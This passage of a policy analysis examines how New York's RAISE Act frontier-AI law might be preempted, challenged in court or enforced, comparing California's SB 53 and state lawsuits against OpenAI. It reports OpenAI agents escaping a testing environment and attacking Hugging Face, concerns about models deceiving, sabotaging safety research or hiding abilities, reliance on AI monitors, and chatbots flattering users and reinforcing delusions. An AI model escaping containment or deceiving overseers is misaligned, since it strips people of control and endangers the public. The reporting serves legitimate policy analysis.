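The grant conditions could stop enforcement without a court ruling, because an agency might offer money only to states that agree not to enforce their AI laws while the grant lasts. New York could refuse the money. If Hochul's administration accepted it, the state would face a dispute over whether the governor can promise that a separately elected attorney general won't sue.

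The order exempts child safety, most rules on data centers, and state governments' own use of AI, but only from the legislation that the president's advisers were to propose to Congress. The task force could still sue over New York's chatbot law for children, although that would be awkward for an administration that had said it would leave child safety to the states.

### What the task force has done

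The US attorney general created the task force on January 9, 2026, in the Justice Department memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). As of early December, there was no public sign that the task force had sued New York over the RAISE Act.

The Justice Department's biggest move against a state came on April 24, when it joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) noted that this was the only state AI law the December order had named. The department argued that the law could force models to produce false results, and objected to its exemption for algorithms designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

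Three days later, a judge temporarily barred Colorado from enforcing the law, before deciding whether xAI was likely to win (NTD, *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado's New AI Law*, 2026). Colorado had repealed the law by July (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026). The administration therefore got rid of the law it disliked most, apparently without a ruling it could use against other states.

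It isn't clear how much of this was the task force's work. Jenner & Block noted that the department's press statement didn't mention the task force. The department also made no claim about interstate commerce, though the order had suggested that argument.

In August the department filed a statement in another xAI case, which challenges Minnesota's ban on AI tools that "nudify" pictures of people. The department criticized the law as broader than federal law but took no position on whether the judge should block it, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban*.

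These cases are of limited use as a template for challenging the RAISE Act. New York's law doesn't require developers to make their models give particular answers, has no diversity exemption, and has no federal counterpart for a court to compare it with.

A newer Justice Department task force instead coordinates the department's own criminal and civil cases involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

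### Bills in Congress

The Great American AI Act would affect the RAISE Act more than any other bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would create federal rules on transparency, incident reporting, whistleblowers and independent verification for frontier AI, and restrict state regulation for three years. If Congress passed it in the spring of 2027, New York might be unable to enforce the RAISE Act until the spring of 2030, when James would have less than a year left in her term.

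Developers would still have duties during those three years, including some that the RAISE Act lacks, such as the whistleblower rules. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good because it would preempt so many state laws. That seems right if the federal rules turn out weak or arrive late. A bill that suspended state laws only once equivalent federal duties were in force would avoid much of the problem.

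The draft has made little progress. Fox-Sowell reported on November 18 that it was still receiving comments and that its sponsors planned to split it into several bills. Industry, civil society and labor groups have opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

It also competes with many other bills. Bullis (2026) reports in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September. One, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their systems. Spangler described that bill in September without mentioning any preemption of state laws. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that there was no consensus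 that month and that Trump still opposed regulation.

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, two days after the RAISE Act takes effect, and any bill it hasn't passed will lapse. Democrats will control the next one. They might accept preemption in return for strong federal rules, but Trump would have to sign those rules. Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption can't happen without a bipartisan deal. An attempt without one failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

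State officials of both parties have lobbied against preemption. Weaver and Cease describe a letter that 36 attorneys general sent to Congress in November 2025, and state lawmakers wrote to oppose the Great American AI Act in June. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reported that state leaders feared losing the power to limit AI's worst effects.

Many of them do want federal regulation. In September 2026, 26 attorneys general urged Congress to immediately set up a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). They can ask for federal rules and still oppose a ban on state ones, since federal law often sets a minimum and lets states go further.

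### Who should make the rules

The White House argues that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies competing with foreign rivals and hurt start-ups most, because they can't afford as many lawyers. The December order adds that some states force ideological bias into models or regulate business beyond their borders. Developers also usually release one version of a model for the whole country, so the strictest state can end up setting the rules for people who never voted for its legislators.

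The point about start-ups is weak against the RAISE Act, which exempts companies with little revenue from its heaviest duties. The point about a patchwork of state laws is stronger. AEI counts three states with frontier AI laws, and even New York and California, which share most of their definitions, set different deadlines for reporting the same incident (72 hours and fifteen days). One extra form is little trouble for OpenAI, but fifty different state definitions of an incident would be a real nuisance and could distract a safety team during an emergency.

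Hochul replies that Washington has abdicated its responsibility, so New York has to act. No federal statute requires a frontier developer to publish a safety framework, follow it, or report a loss of control. James made a similar case for state power when she joined a bipartisan coalition against an earlier preemption proposal. On this view, a patchwork of state laws is better than no protection, and Congress can end the patchwork at any time by passing an adequate law.

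"Abdication" is now a little unfair to Washington. Bullock describes a remarkable shift in the administration's attitude after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, and a June executive order set up an arrangement for the government to examine powerful models before release. But that arrangement is voluntary and secret, so it doesn't give the public what the RAISE Act would. Hochul is right that there is a gap, and the case for preempting the RAISE Act will stay weak until a federal law fills it.

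### Compelled speech

A developer could also ask a court to block the Act. xAI, which has already sued Colorado and Minnesota, is perhaps the most likely plaintiff. It could sue before James brings any case, or wait for her to sue and argue in its defense that the Act is unconstitutional.

The First Amendment limits a state's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts generally let a state require businesses to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about what they sell, if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. They are more suspicious when a state makes a company give opinions on a disputed subject. The RAISE Act's duties differ a good deal on this point:

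| Duty | The developer's best argument | How strong it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a model's release date, languages and restrictions | The state is compelling speech | Weak, because these are plain facts |
| Publishing summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | The state is compelling opinions on a disputed subject | The strongest of the five |
| Not making misleading statements about catastrophic risk | The state is policing a public debate | Weak for advertising, stronger for an executive's essay |
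| Reporting incidents confidentially to DIGIT | The state is compelling speech | Weak, because regulators routinely require accident reports |
| Following its own framework | The state is enforcing views it made the company write down | Weak, because this mostly regulates conduct |

Two 2024 rulings by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, would help a developer challenge the risk summaries. The court ruled against a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech, and against a requirement that online businesses assess how their products might expose children to harmful content. A developer could argue that "catastrophic risk" is as contested as "hate speech", and that New York is forcing it to discuss its products in the state's terms.

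New York would have good answers. Those California laws concerned lawful speech that some people find harmful, while the RAISE Act concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A developer also chooses its own thresholds and may conclude that its model is harmless. The Ninth Circuit's rulings don't bind judges in New York. But X's lawsuit against the state's Stop Hiding Hate Act raises a similar issue in New York, and a broad win for X would be a bad sign for the summaries.

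Courts have split on other AI laws. Fortune (2026) reported that a court had blocked California's election deepfake law on free-speech grounds, while Minnesota's had survived so far. In February a federal appeals court refused to suspend the Minnesota law but let the challenge continue, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026). Those laws punish people for sharing particular content, which the RAISE Act doesn't do, so they are an imperfect guide to how courts would treat it.

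### Burdens on interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden their trade too heavily. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. New York could argue that it also regulates a product offered in the state.

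The ruling that helps developers most came in June 2025, when a federal appeals court kept a Minnesota law on generic drug prices on hold. The court found that the law probably regulated sales "wholly outside of Minnesota," according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Upholds Pause on Minnesota Generic Drug Law* (2025). The RAISE Act is less vulnerable to that objection because it applies only to models with a link to New York and doesn't control the price or terms of a sale anywhere.

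The Act could still reach well beyond New York. If a model that New Yorkers can use injured a factory worker in Japan after a loss of control, the Act would require a report to DIGIT, even though the accident had nothing to do with New York. The state could answer that the same model might injure someone in Buffalo tomorrow, which is a sensible reason to want the report, and writing one takes very little work. A challenge to the Act's reach would be stronger if New York tried to penalize a developer over a model that nobody in the state could use, just because one engineer worked on it from Manhattan.

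The exemption for universities may be easier to attack, because a Massachusetts university that trained a frontier model for research would have duties that Columbia would not. Courts dislike laws that favor in-state institutions, and in 1997 the Supreme Court struck down a Maine tax break that favored charities serving mainly local people. But OpenAI would struggle to show that Columbia's exemption harms it, and a judge could change the exemption and leave the rest of the Act alone.

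### Conflict with federal law

To argue that federal law overrides the RAISE Act, a developer would first need to identify a federal law that conflicts with it. One candidate is Section 230, which protects online services from liability for what their users post. A judge rejected X's argument that Section 230 overrides Minnesota's election deepfake law, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. The argument would be even weaker against the RAISE Act, which deals with a developer's own documents and conduct.

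Federal secrecy rules could cause a narrower conflict. The redaction clause in the New York State Senate's text covers published documents but not incident reports to DIGIT. If an incident happened during classified work for the Pentagon, a developer might be unable to describe it to New York without committing a federal crime. Federal law would take precedence, so the developer could leave out the classified details, but it would still have to report ordinary incidents.

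### How quickly a court could act

A developer would probably ask for a preliminary injunction, which suspends a law while the case continues. In September the judge in the Minnesota "nudification" case denied xAI an injunction without deciding whether the law violated the First Amendment, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). The judge held that xAI hadn't shown irreparable harm, partly because it had waited nearly three months after the law's passage to sue. A developer that sued New York in late December would have waited nine months after Hochul signed the amendments.

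But New York shouldn't rely on that argument. A federal appeals court put Minnesota's law on hold (CBS News, *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*), so a state can win before one judge and soon lose the power to enforce its law. A developer would need to sue both James and the head of the Department of Financial Services, because an order against James alone would leave DIGIT free to collect reports and fees.

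### Using a federal rule instead

The RAISE Act can reduce conflict with Washington because it allows DIGIT to adopt a regulation letting developers report incidents under a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of New York's rule. The federal standard must be at least substantially equivalent to New York's and be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A federal rule that gave developers thirty days to report would presumably not meet the equivalence requirement.

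A developer that wants to use the federal standard must tell DIGIT. It must then follow the standard and send DIGIT a copy of each report at the same time as it reports to federal officials. Breaking the federal standard would also violate the RAISE Act, so New York could make a voluntary federal guideline binding on any developer that chose it. The option covers only incident reports, so the developer's other duties under the Act would remain. DIGIT must withdraw its approval if the federal standard no longer qualifies.

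The federal government's 2026 arrangement for early access to models probably wouldn't qualify. Executive Order 14409, issued in June, called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) said the administration had not published the framework, so it was unclear even which models it covered. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

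A voluntary arrangement can qualify, since even a guidance document can. But letting officials test a model before release is very different from telling them within 72 hours that a released model has hurt someone. DIGIT also can't judge whether the framework is equivalent to New York's rule while the text is secret. If the framework turned out to contain a duty to report incidents, DIGIT could consider that part once it had seen the text.

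The incident-reporting rules in the Great American AI Act look like a better match. But if Congress passed them together with the three-year limit on state laws, New York might have no reporting duty left for them to replace.

### What would survive

The effect on the ASSET unit would depend on who blocked the Act and why. Under the Act, if a court strikes down one part, the rest stays in force. If a court struck down the requirement for risk summaries, a large developer would still have to follow its framework and report a fatal loss of control within 72 hours.

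If a court blocked the whole Act, DIGIT would lose its reports and fees, and the unit could no longer seek penalties from developers that break their own frameworks. Developers would probably keep publishing frameworks, because California requires them. An act of Congress could suspend both states' laws.

If a court ruled against only the RAISE Act, the unit could still enforce its chatbot, privacy and consumer laws. For example, it could use consumer law against a developer that deceived customers about safety. Congress might preempt more than the RAISE Act, depending on the wording of its law, but the child-safety exception in Trump's order suggests that the chatbot laws are more likely to survive than the RAISE Act.

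A preliminary injunction might only postpone the penalties. The Supreme Court has never settled whether a state that eventually wins can punish a company for what it did while the law was on hold, so a cautious developer would keep following its framework during the lawsuit.

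## Whether other states will enforce AI law in the same way

At least ten states had sued OpenAI by the time James announced the ASSET unit on November 17, 2026. California had filed its case the day before. These cases rest mainly on older laws against deceiving or endangering the public, and no attorney general appears to have brought a case under a frontier AI law like the RAISE Act.

### The frontier laws of New York, California and Illinois

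New York's RAISE Act shares most of its definitions with California's SB 53, which took effect a year earlier. Both laws place the heaviest duties on companies that train frontier models and have revenue above $500 million. SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). New York has the same 24-hour rule, but the two laws differ in other ways.

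| | New York (RAISE Act) | California (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2026 |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Who receives the report | DIGIT | Governor's Office of Emergency Services |
| Who can sue for the main penalties | The attorney general | The attorney general |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
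| Whistleblower protection in the law itself | No | Yes, for some employees |
| First annual summary of incidents due | 2028 | 2027 |

If a developer discovered a fatal loss of control over an AI model on March 1, it would have until March 4 to tell New York and until March 16 to tell California. A company covered by both laws will probably write one report and send it to both states by the earlier date. If it sent four such reports late to both states, it could owe up to $10 million in New York and $4 million in California.

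California's penalty section, published by Public.Law as *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, lists the same four punishable failures as New York's, so lawyers in one state could borrow heavily from a complaint filed in the other. California's maximum penalty also started at $10 million. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators cut it to $1 million and limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that result in harm.

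Illinois should be next, as its SB 315 reportedly takes effect in 2027. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, groups SB 315 with the New York and California laws and with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of an emerging consensus on making developers adopt and publish safety frameworks. States that share this approach can still set different deadlines or penalties, as New York and California have. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* predicted that many states would adopt the New York and California frameworks wholesale. That could still happen, but most attorneys general currently have no frontier AI law to enforce.

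### California's first year under SB 53

As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had brought a case under SB 53. In February, within six weeks of the law taking effect, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken it by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework required.

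Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model to reach that level. The watchdog, the Midas Project, argued that the safeguards were therefore required and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

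OpenAI replied that it needed the extra safeguards only if high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said the model had not shown this ability in tests, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it and that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report it published with the model.

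Encode's Nathan Calvin answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. That seems the stronger criticism, because a company that can wait until release day to say what its promise meant can excuse breaking almost any promise. Still, a court case would have been difficult, because Bonta would have had to persuade a judge to read the framework as the Midas Project did or prove that the model had an ability its own developer couldn't reliably measure.

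Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Ten months later, no lawsuit or settlement over the allegation had become public. The office may never have opened an investigation, may have dropped it, or may still be working on it. Nolan wrote that the penalties could run into the millions, but the state would have to prove more than one violation to reach that amount, because the maximum is $1 million per violation.

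The July attack on Hugging Face was a bigger test, and California's emergency services office decided that the law, SB 53, didn't require a report. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED that month that he still thought it was strong. By September he was calling it a mistake that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, and signed a narrower one (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

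Better evidence should be available in 2027. ZwillGen notes that from January 1, California's emergency services office must produce an annual, anonymized summary of incident reports, and the state's attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. If developers have reported almost no incidents there, New York can expect few reports too, because its definition of an incident is nearly identical.

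### Newsom's order on independent audits

In September 2026, Newsom ordered California officials to speed up a new system for independently auditing the safety of AI models, Fox-Sowell reported. He also told them to explore additional requirements for companies that develop the most advanced systems. Imposing a substantial new duty on developers would probably require legislation.

Audits could help with cases like the one the Midas Project raised. Outsiders could only infer whether the safeguards were in place, but an auditor with access to OpenAI's test results and internal policies could have checked. An audit's usefulness to Bonta would depend on who chose the auditor and whether the auditor had to tell the state about a broken promise. The RAISE Act does not set up a system of audits like this.

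### Why California sued OpenAI under older laws

Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, but the heading of the complaint doesn't mention SB 53. It cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with the public's safety or other shared rights. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed by the California Attorney General's Office, says the attack lasted about two and a half days and alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the testing environment.

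The complaint also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow its own internal policies. These accusations resemble two of the failures that SB 53 punishes, but the older Unfair Competition Law is easier to use because it forbids misleading business practices in general. SB 53 covers false statements only if they concern catastrophic risk or the company's framework, and broken policies only if they are part of that framework. The Unfair Competition Law also forbids "unlawful" business practices, so Bonta could still use a violation of SB 53 to support his case.

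The remedies are probably another reason. SB 53's penalty section provides only for money, while Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the risky conduct. Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law are $2,500 per violation, so it would take 400 violations to equal the maximum for one violation of SB 53. But California courts have sometimes counted each person misled as a separate violation, and OpenAI has millions of customers in the state.

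OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). This has some support, as METR has testified to Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). However, a common practice can still be careless, and if other developers have the same weakness, Bonta may have more companies to sue. In September he said that his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*).

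The case also shows how hard investigations can be. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes the subpoena as part of an investigation opened that month. The complaint alleges that the company answered the office's subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Pusateri said that OpenAI had engaged constructively. The office still learned that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and sued less than seven weeks after the September subpoena.

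James could try something similar under section 63(12), New York's counterpart to the Unfair Competition Law, and Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York City. A nuisance claim might be harder. In 2003 a New York appeals court rejected the state's nuisance case against gun manufacturers, partly because criminals, not the manufacturers, had used the guns to hurt people. James could answer that OpenAI's own agents carried out the Hugging Face attack during a test OpenAI was running.

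California has one form of leverage that New York lacks. As the state's supervisor of charities, Attorney General Bonta had a say in OpenAI's 2025 restructuring because a nonprofit controls the company. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) says that after investigating for a year and a half, he won concessions to ensure that the company would prioritize safety.

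### Lawsuits in other states

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. PPC Land (2026) reports that the complaint has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General's Office also wants to hold Altman personally liable, which the RAISE Act's penalties would not do.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for younger users that many competitors lack, including a version of ChatGPT for teenagers introduced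 in August.

None of these nine states needed an AI law to sue. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that the eight October cases rely on laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices and accuse OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests. If a company publicly calls its product safe, an attorney general can challenge that claim in court. The states will find it harder to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death or delusion, but a deception claim may not require such proof.

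*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight complaints share the same lawyers and contain long identical passages. This makes it cheaper for a ninth state to join. It also makes the filings weaker evidence of independent interest than eight separate investigations would be.

States have sued other companies too. Utah sued Snap in June 2025, partly over the chatbot in its Snapchat app, and Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026. Settlements over AI have mostly been small. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million over allegations that included unfair automated lending decisions. Massachusetts used its existing consumer protection and lending laws.

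The largest recent settlement concerned social media. Meta agreed to pay $18 billion over children's safety in August 2026, two months before the eight states sued OpenAI (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). That sum may encourage other attorneys general, but the settlement came almost three years after many states sued Meta in October 2023. If the OpenAI cases took as long, they would end in August 2029.

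### Letters, a task force and a bankruptcy

Many more attorneys general have signed letters about AI than have sued over it. In August 2025, 44 of them warned leading AI companies that they would be held accountable for knowingly harming children. In December, 42 wrote to 13 companies about chatbots that flatter users or encourage delusions, and asked for safeguards, including independent audits. After the Hugging Face attack, 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

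A company can ignore letters like these without breaking any law. But a company that received a detailed warning may later struggle to convince a judge that it didn't know about the problem. Signing a letter requires little from an attorney general, so the long lists of signatures are a poor guide to how many states will pay for a lawsuit.

The bipartisan AI task force is even further from enforcement. The attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah, a Democrat and a Republican, announced it in November 2025 with OpenAI and Microsoft as partners. Officials and developers can use it to discuss new risks and agree on voluntary safeguards. The task force can't issue subpoenas or sue anyone, though its members still can. It may help officials understand the technology, but relying on OpenAI's help with safeguards would be awkward while other states were suing the company over its safeguards.

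A joint filing in Character.AI's bankruptcy falls somewhere between a letter and a lawsuit. On October 14, 40 attorneys general told the court that any sale of the company should protect its users (Illinois Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). The company holds private conversations about users' mental health and relationships, and a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary limits on minors' access. The states didn't ask for a penalty, but they reserved the right to oppose a sale. Unlike a letter, the filing puts their concerns before a judge who has to approve what happens to the data.

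### Specialist teams elsewhere

California planned a specialist AI team before New York did. In February 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Reuters that he was building an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program", according to The Criterion AI, a blog that relayed the interview. He was already investigating xAI over sexual images made with Grok.

Texas has a longer record. In June 2024 its attorney general, Ken Paxton, formed a privacy enforcement team within his consumer protection division. Two months later he sued General Motors for allegedly selling data about people's driving, and in January 2025 he sued the insurer Allstate over similar data collected through phone apps. A specialist team can evidently produce major cases quickly, though the General Motors case was easier to begin because newspapers had already exposed the practice. If an AI developer broke a promise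 in its safety framework, there might be no similar public evidence.

In September 2024, Texas also reached one of the first state settlements over generative AI. Pieces Technologies, which sold software that summarized hospital patients' records, had advertised an extremely low error rate, and Paxton's office alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to disclose how it calculated such figures. The ASSET unit could bring a similar case under section 349 without waiting for the RAISE Act.

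Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton ran for the US Senate in 2026 instead of seeking another term, so it will soon be clear whether the team he created will outlast his time in office.

### A proposal to share confidential reports

A state without a frontier AI law can sue a developer, but it has no right to the safety reports that developers will send to New York. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests sending those reports to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Narayan argues that some of the worst risks may appear before a model reaches the public, because developers often run their most advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model.

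New York is well placed to try this because DIGIT belongs to the Department of Financial Services. State financial regulators already cooperate through shared systems, including one run by the Conference of State Bank Supervisors that lets several states examine a company together and exchange confidential findings. The RAISE Act also allows DIGIT to pass incident reports to other government bodies, so the legislature might not need to act.

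Suppose a developer told DIGIT that one of its AI agents had broken into hospital computers and that a patient had died. If DIGIT decided to share the report, it could remove patients' names and post it where authorized officials in other states could read it. An official in Ohio could warn hospitals there the same day, and an attorney general investigating the developer would know what records to demand.

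This would be most useful to states with no reporting law, but the platform could carry only what developers report, which might be very little under New York's narrow definition. The quarterly summaries of risks from internal use would arrive more regularly and would probably reveal more about unreleased models. But the Act restricts access to those summaries to authorized staff, so DIGIT would need to decide whether officials in other states could qualify.

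A platform built for financial regulators may also send reports to the wrong offices. A banking department in Ohio, for example, might have to pass a report on to the attorney general. New York would need written agreements about who could read the reports and what would happen if a journalist requested them under another state's public-records law. California might not be able to share its own reports in return, because SB 53 lets officials send them to the state's leaders, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", a phrase that may not include agencies in other states.

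The proposal still seems worth trying on a small scale. New York could begin with California, whose officials receive similar reports and already have to keep them confidential. Even a basic arrangement would let the two states check whether a developer had reported an incident to only one of them.

### What to expect in 2027

Federal pressure has not stopped the lawsuits so far. Eight of the ten states that have sued OpenAI have Republican attorneys general, even though President Trump opposes strong state regulation of AI. The suits rely on general consumer law, which is harder for the administration to challenge than a law written for AI, and many of the allegations concern children's safety, which Trump's order on state AI laws partly exempts. However, interest isn't evenly split between the parties, and the October group was much smaller than the 42 attorneys general who took part in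 the 2023 litigation against Meta.

If Bonta obtains OpenAI's internal records and they become public at trial, other states can use them without repeating his investigation, which will probably make later cases easier. A ruling that an escaped AI agent can be a public nuisance would also help some of those states, but a ruling for OpenAI would make the theory less attractive everywhere.

Cost discourages states from bringing frontier AI cases, which need technical experts and may take years. A small state could spend the same money on several ordinary fraud cases. States often reduce the cost by hiring private law firms that take a share of any recovery, but that works better for a consumer case potentially worth billions than for a RAISE Act case with a $1 million maximum.

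Developers could also avoid some cases by cooperating. In August OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of new models while companies train and test them, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. The rule would cover much of the conduct in Bonta's lawsuit. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said the rule might help prevent disasters but would also burden OpenAI's smaller competitors. OpenAI still faced a lawsuit three months after its request, so attorneys general evidently want more than support for future rules.

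Attorneys general will most likely bring several more consumer protection cases against chatbot companies in 2027, many of them in states with no frontier law. California and New York might bring one or two cases under their frontier laws, most likely over a missing document or a clearly broken promise. If Bonta settles with OpenAI first, other states may prefer to join the settlement, especially if it requires the company to monitor all its tests. OpenAI couldn't easily limit that monitoring to California, so people in other states would benefit even if their attorneys general had not sued.
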